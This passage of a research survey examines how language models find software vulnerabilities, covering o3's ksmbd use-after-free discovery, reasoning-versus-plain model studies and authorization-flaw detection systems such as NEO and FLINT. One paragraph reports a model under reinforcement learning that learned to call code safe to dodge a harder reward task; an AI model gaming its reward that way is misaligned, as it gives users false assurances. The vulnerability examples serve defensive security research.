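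There is also a good case that the new flaw's resemblance to the known one helped o3 find it. Both flaws free the same field through the same function, so anyone who searched the file for calls to `ksmbd_free_user` would find both. Heelan had also asked for use-after-free errors and mentioned concurrency, so o3 did not have to decide what kind of flaw to look for. A reader named Ryan objected on Heelan's blog that language models do not reason or understand code, and that the new flaw's close relation to the one in the benchmark was unsurprising.

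That objection needs a small correction, because o3 could not have extended a first discovery to a second. Heelan did not show it the known flaw as an example, and each run started fresh. The similarity between the two flaws matters instead because the instructions and the choice of code suited both equally well.

Similar flaws had also been public for two years. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session User Object Race Condition Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) describes a missing lock that affected logoff requests in ksmbd. Jeon's *ksmbd* patch for that flaw makes logoff wait for all connections in the session, because a logoff on one connection could release data that a request on another was using. Jeon (2024) repaired another use-after-free involving session logoff in *ksmbd*. All three texts appeared before o3's release, so its training data may have included them.

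In a *ksmbd* patch after 2023, Jeon removed the wait for other connections, on the ground that the session would survive until they had all closed. The session did survive, but the logoff function was releasing the user record separately. The public descriptions of the 2025 flaw do not mention this change, so its role is an inference, but o3's explanation depends on the wait being absent. Removing the wait also made the code behave more as it had before the 2023 fix, so a model that merely repeated the old description of the problem would have been right again.

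A tester could help settle this by restoring the wait, so that logoff could no longer collide with requests on other connections, and running o3 again. If o3 kept reporting the flaw at the same rate, it was probably responding to the code's resemblance to known flaws, but if the reports stopped, it was probably following the order of events. Heelan did not publish such a comparison.

He told Ryan that the philosophical question did not interest him. When he wrote that o3 "was able to comprehend" the flaw, he meant that it had solved the problem. He would say the same of a fuzzer, a program that looks for crashes by trying huge numbers of inputs. He found it more useful to think of a language model as something to sample from repeatedly. He argued that with a reliable way to check the answers, it would not matter if 99 percent of them were nonsense.

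That is a reasonable position for a team looking for flaws, but it doesn't explain how the correct answers come about, which matters for judging what reasoning adds. o3 recognized that ksmbd protected the session but not the user record. This distinction fits the current code closely and is hard to explain by resemblance alone. But the report was one of many, most of them wrong, and Heelan noticed it because it was right. The experiment shows that o3 could produce a correct analysis of shared state when it knew which class of flaw to look for, but not that it could do so often.

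### What a class label leaves out

*CVE-2025-37899* (2025), a log of changes to the flaw's public record, lists the flaw under CWE-416, use-after-free. That class also includes MITRE's error-logging example, where a reader can spot the error in a few lines of code without thinking about threads or protocols.

Closely related flaws can also have different labels. OSV's *CVE-2023-32256* (2025) describes the 2023 logoff flaw as a collision between two connections that can cause a use-after-free, but lists it under a different class. NVD's *CVE-2023-32257* (2023) lists a similar flaw under two other classes.

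| ksmbd flaw | What goes wrong | Class label |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-32256 | Logoff collides with a request to close a file | CWE-421, a race condition involving another channel |
| CVE-2023-32257 | Logoff collides with a login request | CWE-667, improper locking, and CWE-362, race condition |
| CVE-2025-37778 | A failed second login leaves an old address in use | CWE-416, use-after-free |
| CVE-2025-37899 | Logoff collides with a request on another connection | CWE-416, use-after-free |

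A study that sorted these flaws by label would group the 2025 logoff flaw with the Kerberos flaw, which needs only a single thread, rather than with the 2023 logoff flaw, which it resembles much more.

A vulnerability can be hard to find because it is difficult to work out what the program does or to know what it should do. Only the first difficulty applies to the logoff flaw, since ksmbd's developers clearly didn't want a thread to use freed memory. For Route B in the invoicing application, the behaviour is obvious and only the policy is in doubt. Finding the Indico bug, with its overwritten variable, involved some of both difficulties.

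A vulnerability's class indicates what kind of rule a program has broken, but very little about how much code, how many threads or how many steps a reader must follow to see the flaw. o3's discovery is therefore weak evidence about authorization and business-logic flaws. It suggests that a reasoning model can sometimes trace complicated behaviour, which would help with any flaw that is hard to trace. But this flaw did not depend on an unwritten policy, so finding it does not show whether the model can work one out.

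In a July 2026 patch, Montgomery fixed a logic flaw in the same source file, where ksmbd performed login steps in the wrong order. With an older login method called NTLM, ksmbd could end a user's previous session before it had verified the new login. Unlike the memory error, this flaw can be recognised without finding any misuse of memory, because the fault is that ksmbd acts for someone whose identity is still unproven. Montgomery used Anthropic's Claude Code for parts of the patch, but told it which ordering problem to look for, and the Kerberos function already had the steps in the right order. The patch therefore does not test whether a model would have found the flaw alone.

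### Later models

Heelan promised another post on how o3 performed on all the ksmbd flaws he had found, and told a reader that he would include Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models in new experiments. Neither set of results appears to be public, and nobody seems to have repeated the benchmark with newer models. *On the coming industrialisation of exploit generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) describes his next large experiment, which involved a different task and different software.

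Other people have since found flaws in ksmbd with newer models. *getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes* (2026) describes a team of agents that found two, both of which made ksmbd write past the end of a reply buffer. OpenAI's gpt-5.3-codex found them, and so did a modified version of Qwen 3.5, a much smaller open model, after a couple of days with a program that checked its findings. The post calls both flaws "boring overflows" that needed only focused expert attention. These results show that later models can find real errors in the same software, but the agents' scaffold did much more than Heelan's script, and neither flaw required following two connections through a shared session.

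Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a test closer to Heelan's in design, though it used a different flaw, in OpenBSD's networking code. Semgrep gave several newer models the full source file and ran each of them repeatedly. In each of the first four runs, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all named the wrong function as their main finding. Qwen 3.6+ mentioned the right function each time but put a different bug first. As with o3 on 12,000 lines, a capable model could miss a memory error when it had to find it in a large amount of code.

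Heelan's post, the patches and o3's reports have been on the public web since 2025, so a newer model run on his benchmark today might find both flaws because the answers were in its training data.

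## The same code with and without extended reasoning

Heelan's test could not show how much of o3's success came from reasoning, because o3 and Claude Sonnet differed in many other ways. Several academic studies isolate the effect of reasoning better. They compare ordinary and reasoning models that share a base, train one small model twice, or run a single model at different effort levels. In most of them, the models judge whether short pieces of C or C++ code are vulnerable. The models don't have to search a whole application, so the results mainly reflect how well they judge code they are given. In several of these tests, reasoning reduced false alarms more than it increased the number of flaws found.

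### One model with its reasoning on and off

In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with its reasoning version. Alibaba released Qwen3-8B as one model whose reasoning users can turn on or off, so both versions probably have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The test used 114 samples of real code, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. A flaw counted as found only if the model also named the right cause, which GPT-5 checked against a reference explanation.

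The counts below follow from the published percentages. The F1 score combines precision and recall as `2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)` and is high only when both are high.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Flaws found (of 57) | False alarms (of 57) | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain question | Off | 31 | 27 | 54% |
| Plain question | On | 34 | 17 | 63% |
| Work step by step | Off | 44 | 33 | 66% |
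| Work step by step | On | 40 | 22 | 67% |

Turning reasoning on reduced false alarms by 10 under one instruction and by 11 under the other. The number of flaws found hardly changed, rising by three in one case and falling by four in the other. The instruction to work step by step also helped the ordinary version a lot, reducing the reasoning version's lead in F1 from 9 points to less than 2. An ordinary model that writes out its analysis can therefore provide some of the benefit people attribute to reasoning models.

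The benefit also depends on the model. For Llama3.1-Nemo-8B, another small model with a reasoning version, reasoning raised F1 by about 2 points with the plain question and made no difference with the step-by-step instruction.

### DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 and its ordinary model V3 from the same base model, so they are another fairly close pair. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* compares them in a test called CORRECT. The researchers collected 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from 364 projects, covering 99 weakness classes, and tested 13 models on 400 of the pairs.

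Each model received the functions that the code calls, along with type definitions and global variables. The prompt also gave the correct weakness class and marked the suspicious lines. The models therefore only had to judge a suspected flaw, without first having to find it as a reviewer of a whole application would. As in Lu and colleagues' test, a correct verdict on vulnerable code counted only if the explanation was also right. GPT-4o judged the explanations and agreed with human reviewers in 91 of 99 cases.

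R1 reached 67 percent accuracy, while smaller models reached about 60 percent. R1 was right about both versions of the code in 37 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. V3 and R1 both had precision close to 80 percent, but even the best models found only about half the flaws.

The researchers then read the cases in which one of the two models correctly cleared patched code and the other raised a false alarm.

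| Cause of the false alarm | V3 wrong, R1 right | R1 wrong, V3 right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Did not notice the patch | 6 | 2 |
| Gave almost no analysis | 2 | 0 |
| Made a mistake in a reasoning step | 8 | 13 |
| Reached the right answer, then changed it | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 21 |

R1 was less likely to overlook the patch, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06). More often, it noticed the patch but wrongly judged it inadequate. In six cases, R1 correctly identified the flaw or its fix and then contradicted itself. The researchers attribute these errors to overthinking, and V3 made none of them.

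R1 also made more of these false alarms in total (21 to 16), so this comparison does not repeat the improvement seen with Qwen3-8B. However, a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The table is more useful as evidence that reasoning changes the kind of mistake a model makes. R1's reports are more likely to contain a detailed argument with one wrong step, which takes a developer longer to reject than a report that ignores the patch.

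### Training one model twice

Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in two ways. They trained one version to write out its reasoning, using examples from two larger reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, and the other to give only the answer. They left some weakness classes and all Java code out of the training data to test how well each version handled unfamiliar cases.

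| Test set | F1, answer only | F1, with reasoning | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Python, all classes | 79.7% | 72.3% | −7.4 |
| Python, unseen classes | 49.7% | 71.9% | +22.2 |
| C, all classes | 78.4% | 73.7% | −4.7 |
| C, unseen classes | 68.3% | 77.6% | +9.3 |
| Java | 72.7% | 87.0% | +14.3 |

In these figures, the reasoning version did worse on the full Python and C sets but better on unseen classes and on Java, although the paper describes it as better overall. Without reasoning, the Python score was 30 points lower on unseen classes than on the full set. With reasoning, the difference was less than half a point.

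Reasoning almost closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of flaw in this experiment, though partly by lowering the score on the full set. This result is the best support in these studies for the idea that a reasoning model depends less on having seen similar flaws before. It is uncertain whether that helps with authorization, because flaws in this test's unseen classes still break general security rules. The model may have read about those rules before Nie and colleagues trained it, whereas an ownership rule is specific to one application.

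Part of the reasoning version's advantage could also come from the security knowledge in its training data. Its worked examples explained why code was vulnerable, which passed on knowledge from much larger models, whereas the answer-only version saw only the labels. When R1 and QwQ-32B both kept getting a sample wrong, Nie and colleagues wrote guidance for that weakness class by hand and asked the models again.

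The Python test set is also small, with 142 samples, and only 6 of its 24 classes are unseen. All the Java samples come from Juliet, a collection of artificial test programs whose C and C++ versions were in the training data. The Java result may therefore come from the model recognizing exercises it had already seen in C or C++.

### Longer reasoning by the same model

Effort levels allow a cleaner comparison because the model stays the same. The CORRECT study tested OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on three broad weakness categories, with the model using on average more than 500, 1,000 and 5,000 reasoning tokens respectively. Accuracy rose with effort, but going from medium to high added less than 5 percentage points for about five times as many tokens. With 50 pairs per category, that is fewer than 15 additional correct answers out of 300, so chance could account for much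 of the gain.

The paper's introduction mentions this gain next to a loss of about 10 percent in recall, so a reader could think o3-mini had both. The loss occurred in a different model, with 14 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The researchers lengthened this model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to finish. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points as the reasoning grew from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. It then declined as recall dropped, and eventually fell below its starting level. Beyond 4,000 tokens, the model often repeated itself.

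Adding "Wait" is a crude way to make a model think longer, and the results may be weak evidence about models whose developers trained them to reason for longer. The overall accuracy of o3-mini did not decline at its highest reasoning setting.

The researchers also used the extra computation to generate three, five or eight independent answers and take a majority vote. At least for the 14-billion-parameter model, voting among several short attempts worked better than using the same tokens for one long attempt. With voting, accuracy generally rose, except in the category that includes injection, and recall stayed stable or improved.

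Nie and colleagues found less benefit from voting, with their reasoning model gaining little or nothing from 4, 8 or 16 attempts. Training it on summaries of the original reasoning chains made its answers much shorter and improved its scores, so much of the original length was probably unnecessary. They conclude that finding vulnerabilities does not require long reasoning. That conclusion goes further than their evidence, because they report average answer length (362 tokens for their model) but not accuracy at different lengths.

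R1 and o3-mini both came out in January 2025, and companies have since released much stronger reasoning models, so the point at which more tokens stopped helping these two is now mainly of historical interest.

### Fewer false alarms at the cost of missed flaws

A plausible explanation for the drop in recall is that each additional check gives a model another chance to dismiss a suspicion, including a correct one. CORRECT describes the 14-billion-parameter model as becoming more conservative as its reasoning grew longer.

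*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025), also known as VulnSage, reports a similar pattern. The study tested ten models on 593 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel, Mozilla's software and Xen, which runs virtual machines. One prompt asked the models to verify their findings before answering. With that prompt, two small versions of R1 and five models specialised in code produced the following results.

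| Models | Correct on vulnerable code | Correct on patched code | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning models | 49% | 73% | 61% |
| Code models | 61% | 58% | 60% |

The reasoning and non-reasoning models were about equally accurate on average. The reasoning models reported flaws less often, so they missed more real ones and wrongly flagged less of the patched code. The two groups contain different model families, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The difference was in the same direction but smaller between two 32-billion-parameter models. R1 correctly classified 45 percent of the vulnerable samples and 73 percent of the patched ones, while Qwen2.5-coder correctly classified 53 and 69 percent.

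Training can make this trade-off much larger. Lu and colleagues developed DAGVUL, a method in which the model must name the earlier steps that each reasoning step relies on. Training rewards the model for complete chains and correct conclusions. After ordinary training on worked examples, Qwen3-8B found 49 of 57 flaws and raised 46 false alarms. After DAGVUL training, it found 33 flaws and raised only 3 false alarms. A team that checks every report by hand would read 36 reports instead of 95 but miss 16 more flaws.

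Nie and colleagues saw the same tendency when they tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model according to its results. To earn the full reward on vulnerable code, their model had to name the right weakness class as well as flag the code as vulnerable. It began to call much more code safe. They suspect it had learned to avoid the harder task, and they did not use this training in the final model.

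A bias towards answering "safe" could be especially harmful for authorization flaws, because an ownership check missing from the code shown could always be in another file. These studies do not measure whether reasoning models dismiss authorization flaws more often for that reason.

### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues tested ten models, including four reasoning models, on 114 vulnerable pieces of code and the patched version of each. A verdict can be right by luck, so GPT-5 again judged whether each explanation matched the known cause, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 400 judgements.

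Without a hint about the weakness class, the models gave the right verdict 1,172 times out of 2,280, or 51 percent, about as often as guessing would. In 35 percent of those correct verdicts, the explanation was wrong. When the prompt named the weakness class, 54 percent of verdicts were right, and 26 percent of those had a wrong explanation. Across both prompts, 30.3 percent of correct verdicts had a wrong explanation. Grok-4, a reasoning model from xAI, gave a wrong explanation for about 30 percent of its correct verdicts without the hint.

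In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified a function as vulnerable but flagged the wrong line. The real flaw was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text, and the model described that call as "good practice". Changing the flagged line would have left the flaw in place. The equivalent mistake for an authorization flaw would be to correctly report a route as unsafe but recommend a login check when it needs an ownership check.

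Lu and colleagues also tested whether correct explanations depended on the code's appearance. In 100 artificial programs from Juliet, they renamed variables, inserted unused code and made other changes that left the flaw intact. The F1 scores below take the explanation into account and come from the prompt without a hint.

| Model | Original code | Reworded code | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
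| DeepSeek-V3 | 52% | 12% | −40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 58% | −17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 23% | −46 |
| Grok-4 | 69% | 24% | −46 |

Comparing V3 with R1 suggests that reasoning made R1 less dependent on names and other surface features. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 are also reasoning models, and their scores fell even more than V3's. When the prompt named the weakness class, both scored much higher on the reworded code, at 80 and 73 percent. They could evidently still analyze the code but needed to know what kind of flaw to look for. In Heelan's test, the instructions gave o3 the same kind of help.

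### Differences between weakness classes

None of these averages shows whether reasoning helps more with authorization flaws than with other kinds. The CORRECT study comes closest because it gives separate scores for ten broad categories. The table lists the six common ones, with the best F1 any model achieved on each.

| Category | Typical flaw | Best F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Incorrect calculation (CWE-682) | Integer overflow | 71.3% |
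| Improper control of a resource (CWE-664) | Out-of-bounds read | 70.0% |
| Insufficient control of program flow (CWE-691) | Infinite loop | 68.1% |
| Poor adherence to coding standards (CWE-710) | Use of a null pointer | 66.7% |
| Improper access control (CWE-284) | Missing or faulty permission check | 60.5% |
| Improper neutralization (CWE-707) | Injection | 60.5% |

Access control scored about 10 points below the category that includes most memory errors, but the same as the category that includes injection. The researchers attribute the four higher scores to simpler, fixed patterns and the two lower ones to complex application scenarios, an explanation that fits access control better than injection. In this test, at least, flaws that depend on a policy were not consistently harder for the models than flaws with recognizable patterns.

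Each of these categories also had only 50 pairs, so a 10-point difference could be due to chance. The best score in each row may come from a different model, so the table does not show how R1 did on access control or how much it gained over V3.

The researchers' test of reasoning length covered three categories, which did not include access control. Reasoning models had the largest advantage on control of program flow, a moderate one on resource errors and a smaller one on neutralization. MITRE's hierarchy places race conditions and workflow errors (CWE-841) under control of program flow, so the gain there may be relevant to business logic. But the paper's example for the category is an infinite loop, which a reader can recognize without knowing what the application is for.

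Zibaeirad reported that reasoning models did especially well on race conditions, in which the result depends on the order of events, but the scores show only a modest strength in one model with one prompt. The smallest version of R1 scored 69.2 percent on race conditions with the prompt that asked for verification. It scored 65.1 percent on buffer overflows and averaged about 63 percent over all classes. The 69.2 percent is not a detection rate, because it combines finding flaws with recognizing patches.

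### A doubtful line between reasoning and patterns

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) sorted 14 weakness classes into those that require reasoning and those that a model can detect by matching patterns. They gave eight models identical code and changed only the accompanying text. In one test, the text described the code's author as either a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer. Information about the code's author changed recall by an average of 17.0 points on the reasoning classes and 8.6 points on the pattern classes.

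Their division is hard to accept as it stands. They count race conditions as pattern-matchable, although someone reading the code usually has to work out which orders of events are possible. They also put use-after-free in the reasoning group and double free (releasing the same memory twice) in the pattern group, although both require following a piece of memory from its release to a later operation. The ksmbd logoff flaw was a race condition that caused a use-after-free, so its group would depend on which of the two labels it was given.

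The results are sensitive to these choices. Moving race conditions and double free to the reasoning group would shrink the difference between the groups from 8.4 points to less than 5. In another of their tests, the prompt stressed either the benefit of clearing safe code or the harm of missing a flaw. Averaging their published figures for that test gives nearly equal changes of 25.7 points for the reasoning classes and 24.8 for the pattern classes.

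The study also can't show what reasoning adds, because the prompts told the models not to explain their thinking and limited explanations to ten words. Its results do show that recall alone can be misleading. When the prompt stressed the benefit of clearing safe code, OpenAI's GPT 5.2 flagged 69 percent of the vulnerable C and C++ samples and 67 percent of the patched ones. When the prompt stressed the consequences of missing a flaw, it flagged 91 and 89 percent. Recall rose by more than 20 points, which is more than four times the accuracy gain from o3-mini's highest effort level, but the model was no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code.

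### The shortage of authorization flaws

Few of the samples in these studies involve authorization. CORRECT tests 50 pairs in its access-control category, which also includes login flaws. Zibaeirad's collection includes 78 flaws labelled as permission or access-control problems, but the discussion of results by class deals mainly with memory errors and race conditions. Lu and colleagues give separate error rates for five classes, all of them memory or integer errors. None of Shahriar and colleagues' 14 classes is for authorization flaws. Nie and colleagues report their comparison by programming language, not by class.

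The authorization flaws that do appear may also differ from those in web applications. A permission check in an operating system often follows a convention repeated throughout the code, so a reader can notice where it is missing. In a web application, the rule that customers can see only their own invoices may appear in just a few routes, so a missing check may be harder to notice.

CORRECT also leaves out information that authorization often requires. Its context includes the functions that the code calls, to a depth of two, but not the functions that call it, so a model would not see an ownership check that happens before the function runs. CORRECT also deliberately omits postconditions, which state what should be true after a function has finished, partly because they often depend on what developers expect. It estimates that only 4 percent of patches needed them. Omitting them is reasonable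 for memory errors but not for authorization flaws, which depend on those expectations.

A model's prior knowledge can also make up for missing context, which complicates the comparison. When Nie and colleagues tested models on whole projects, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified some use-after-free flaws in the web server Nginx even though the input left out code needed to find them. The researchers suspect that the models had already learned how Nginx processes requests. The smaller VulnLLM-R missed some of these flaws, and more reasoning would not have supplied the missing facts.

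## Judging whether an authorization check is right

A model that can see the right code must still decide whether a check protects the object the caller is asking for. Duarte and colleagues call this a reading task. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested how well models do it, and most varied how much code the model saw without changing its reasoning.

### Where the protection is

In November 2025, Semgrep went back to the IDOR reports from its six-class study and added a third agent, Codex with OpenAI's newer GPT-5-Codex. Its researchers sorted all 108 reports by where the application's protection was:

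- **None:** nothing checks access to the object.
- **Local:** all the relevant logic is in one function or file.
- **Scattered:** the check is in other files or layers, or uses the application's own system of roles.
- **Implicit:** the web framework or middleware (code that handles requests on their way to a route) runs the check automatically, so the route contains no visible call to it.

The table gives correct reports out of all reports.

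| Protection | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (o4-mini, high reasoning) | Codex (GPT-5-Codex) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 of 16 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 5 |
| Local | 3 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 25 |
| Scattered | 0 of 19 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 10 |
| Implicit | 0 of 18 | 0 of 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Total given by Semgrep | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 44 |

Claude Code's first two cells add up to 14, but Semgrep gives a total of 13, so one of the cells is probably too high by one. The discrepancy matters little compared with the 37 reports on scattered and implicit protection, which were all wrong.

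Semgrep concludes that the agents judge authorization best when everything relevant is in one place, but part of this result follows from the categories. If nothing checks access, a report is correct unless the data is meant to be public. If a check exists in another file, a report is correct only if that check is faulty. The table therefore shows that Claude Code often overlooked checks in other files, but not whether it would notice a faulty one.

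The high score for missing protection also depends on one application, where Claude Code made ten of its correct reports. Only three of Claude Code's correct reports concerned local protection, so at least seven of its eleven correct reports of missing protection came from that application.

GPT-5-Codex's results do not fit Semgrep's conclusion. Most of its reports concerned local protection, and only 1 of those 25 was correct, compared with 3 of 6 for Claude Code (p ≈ 0.02). It evidently raised false alarms even when the whole check was in one file. Semgrep mentions that the agents often flagged routes that return deliberately public data, such as public profiles, a mistake that seeing more code would not prevent.

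### An overlooked check and a useless one

One of Semgrep's examples of a false report involves a route that looks unprotected. In simplified form, the code has three parts:

```python
# The route
def show_project(project_id):
    return to_json(load_project(project_id))

# The function it calls
def load_project(project_id):
    project = db.get(Project, project_id)
    if not project.user_has_access(current_user):
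        raise Forbidden()
    return project

# The method that function calls
def user_has_access(self, user):
    return user is not None and self.owner_id == user.id
```

The route takes a number from the request and returns the matching project, just as route B returned an invoice. A reader who stops there will wrongly report an IDOR. The next function rejects callers who lack access, and the method below it gives access only to the owner.

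The Indico bug with the overwritten variable, CVE-2025-59034, is the opposite case, in which a check is present but useless. Claude Code found it, and Semgrep reported it to Indico's developers. The essential lines are these:

```python
def export_user(self, user):             # user is the caller
    user = User.get(self._user_id)       # user is now the requested account
    if not user.can_be_modified(user):   # compares that account with itself
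        raise HTTPAPIError("No access", 403)
    return [UserSchema().dump(user)]
```

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-59034 Detail* (2025), the flaw was in an older interface for retrieving user details, and Indico fixed it in version 3.3.8.

Finding this authorization flaw takes little knowledge of Indico's policy. The function contains an error message for callers without access, so its developer clearly meant to refuse some of them, and a check that nobody can fail is wrong whatever the exact policy is. The reader has to notice that a name has changed its meaning, and a chain of reasoning should help with that kind of step-by-step work.

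### Reasoning or missing context

Claude Code could open any file in the application, so it usually had access to the information that would have prevented a report like the one on `show_project`. Semgrep's researchers blame the agents' narrow scope, which was typically one function and at best one file. They add that prompting the model to look for authorization mechanisms can sometimes correct the mistake, though this usually takes several prompts and the model may still make false assumptions. If they are right, the model can understand such a check once it reads it, but Semgrep gives no counts for these corrections.

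Semgrep did not run a direct test, which would give a model all three parts of the project example together, at low and at high reasoning effort. If the false report disappeared at both settings, the problem would be missing context, but if it disappeared only at high effort, reasoning would have made the difference.

The o4-mini results don't show whether more reasoning helps a model judge authorization checks, even though Semgrep ran it at high reasoning. It filed only five reports, and none were on unprotected code, where Claude Code made most of its correct reports, so they give little evidence of its judgement. Semgrep also did not run o4-mini at a lower reasoning setting for comparison.

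### The same model with more code

Later work varied the context directly. *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes NEO, a system that looks for ways users can gain rights they should not have. It works on applications built from microservices, which are separate programs, often written in different languages, that send requests to one another. An operation and its authorization check may therefore be in different programs.

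In an example based on a flaw found in an application called Mall4cloud, Alice asks to change her role to developer. A gateway confirms her login, a second service passes the request on, and a third changes the role. The third service has an authorization check, `can_switch_roles(user)`, which Alice passes because she is allowed to switch roles. But the check ignores which role she requested, so she can become an admin by replacing `dev` with `admin` in the request. To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to find the check, read its code, and compare what it tests with what the operation requires.

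NEO divides this work between a language model, by default Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a static analyzer. The model first lists the operations that need protection. The analyzer then traces which of them an outside request can reach, including across services. Finally, the model follows each path, looks for checks and judges whether they are sufficient. At any point, the model can retrieve more code by name, statement type, data flow or call relationships.

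On 25 applications, NEO produced 51 reports, of which 39 were correct and 24 described previously unknown flaws. Four of the applications had a total of 20 verified flaws, and NEO found 17 of them and produced four false reports. NEO itself had discovered two of the 20, so it found 15 of the 18 flaws that other people had reported.

Li and colleagues also ran a version that could retrieve surrounding code only once, after the tracing had finished.

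| Retrieval of code | Correct reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Once | 27 | 31 | 47% |
| Whenever the model asked | 39 | 12 | 76% |

The same model made far fewer mistakes when it could keep requesting code. The difference in correct reports is biased in favor of the full version, because 24 of the 42 flaws on the list were included only because NEO had found them. That bias does not affect the drop in false reports. Of the 12 false reports that remained, only four involved a check NEO had failed to find, for instance in a configuration file. In the other eight, NEO had treated code that runs in the user's browser as server code. By contrast, 37 of Claude Code's 46 false reports in Semgrep's test concerned scattered or implicit protection.

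Access to more code does not help if the model cannot find the relevant part. Li and colleagues gave the same task, prompt strategy and time limit to EnIGMA, an agent that explores files with ordinary search commands. It produced 15 correct reports and 14 false ones. In one application, a single path ran through more than 35 functions, and the searches returned so much irrelevant code that EnIGMA gave up. EnIGMA did find two flaws that NEO missed, because NEO's analyzer could not follow certain function calls in JavaScript. Semgrep similarly wrote in 2026 that a model can judge whether a check covers the right object only if it reads the right few functions.

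A study of repairs gives further evidence that context matters. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) told eight models about 46 known flaws and asked for fixes. A fix counted only if it blocked the attack and still let legitimate users do their work. On average, the models succeeded in 51 percent of cases when they saw only the files that the official fix had changed, and in 66 percent when they started from a list of the application's files and could request any of them.

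In one failed patch, a model tried to stop users from re-enabling disabled accounts in the wiki software XWiki by checking a property called `disabled`. XWiki actually uses a property called `active`, defined in a file the model had not seen. Reasoning about the visible code could not have established that name. However, models that could request files also had more turns, so the added context may not explain the whole gain.

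Among the models' patches that applied and compiled, extra files reduced the share with a wrong or incomplete authorization rule from 32 to 18 percent, but this remained the most common fault. People make such mistakes too. Five of the 46 official patches failed at least one of the researchers' tests. In the medical-records software OpenEMR, one official patch looked up the requested appointment in the patient's own list and treated its position as true or false. The first position is 0, which counts as false, so the patch could deny a patient access to the first appointment in their list. OpenEMR corrected this nearly two years later.

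### Checks that only look right

*Suspected Until Inspected* (November 2026) includes a more deceptive version of the Indico mistake. A business-intelligence platform lets users delete access tokens, which programs use to log in on their behalf. Before deleting a token, the code calls a standard authorization library with a description of the token to check whether the caller may delete it. But the code fills in the owner's identity from the caller, not from the stored token. The library therefore checks whether the caller may delete their own token, and the check always passes. Anyone with an account who learns the identifier of another user's token can delete that token.

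The researchers asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to find authorization flaws in this code, and it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, it cited the useless check.

Their system, FLINT, lets the model propose checks but not approve them. For each route, the model lists the stored objects that a request can select, the operations on them, and the lines that supposedly restrict the caller. A conventional program then tests every such line. It traces whether each value came from the caller, the request or a stored record, and confirms that a failed check ends the request. It also gives the caller a level of authority over each object:

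`none (0) < read (1) < write (2) < full (3)`

Reading requires authority level 1, while changing, creating or deleting requires level 2. Where two branches of the code rejoin, FLINT keeps the lower level, so a check that a caller can skip doesn't raise the caller's authority. In the token example, none of the values given to the library came from the stored token, so FLINT rejected the check, left the caller's authority at 0, and reported the deletion.

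The researchers used FLINT to find 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 popular applications, and confirmed each with a working attack. In 41, the application checked the wrong object, and in 40 it had no check. Most of the other 31 involved a check that trusted an identity supplied by the caller, did not stop the request, or required too weak a permission. FLINT's design may make it more likely to find such flaws, but they were clearly not rare.

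The researchers also compared FLINT with other ways of using the same model. They tested 69 routes as they were before and after developers repaired them. The direct audit gave the model the same code that FLINT used and asked for flaws. The trusting version accepted most of the checks that the model had listed for FLINT. Claude Code and Codex could read the whole repository and ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead of their usual models. The percentages are averages over 35 repositories.

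| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct audit | 47% | 11% | 37% |
| Trusting version | 71% | 37% | 39% |
| FLINT | 85% | 27% | 63% |
| Claude Code | 92% | 12% | 80% |
| Codex | 97% | 23% | 74% |

The direct audit missed more than half of the vulnerable versions even though it had the code that FLINT started from, including the functions each route called to a depth of two. Missing context therefore does not fully explain its errors. But the same model did much better inside a coding agent, and both agents found the token flaw that it had missed in the direct audit. It could judge many of these checks when it had more code, more steps or more time to think, though the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. FLINT ran the model at low thinking effort, the agents used their default settings, and Claude Code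 took four to five times as much model time as FLINT.

The agents' lead is less certain on new flaws. Of 41 vulnerable routes that the researchers discovered themselves, Claude Code flagged 34 but correctly identified the operation an attacker would abuse in only 21. Codex flagged 40 and identified the operation in 23, while FLINT flagged 33 and identified it in 28. Some of the agents' success on the repaired routes could also come from training data, since those fixes were public.

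### Faulty logic and insufficient permission

In the study's most informative test, the researchers took working fixes and changed each one so that the original attack succeeded again, even though a check was still there. The table shows how many of these broken fixes each method flagged.

| Damage to the check | Direct audit | FLINT | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requires too weak a permission | 4 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
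| Tests someone other than the caller | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
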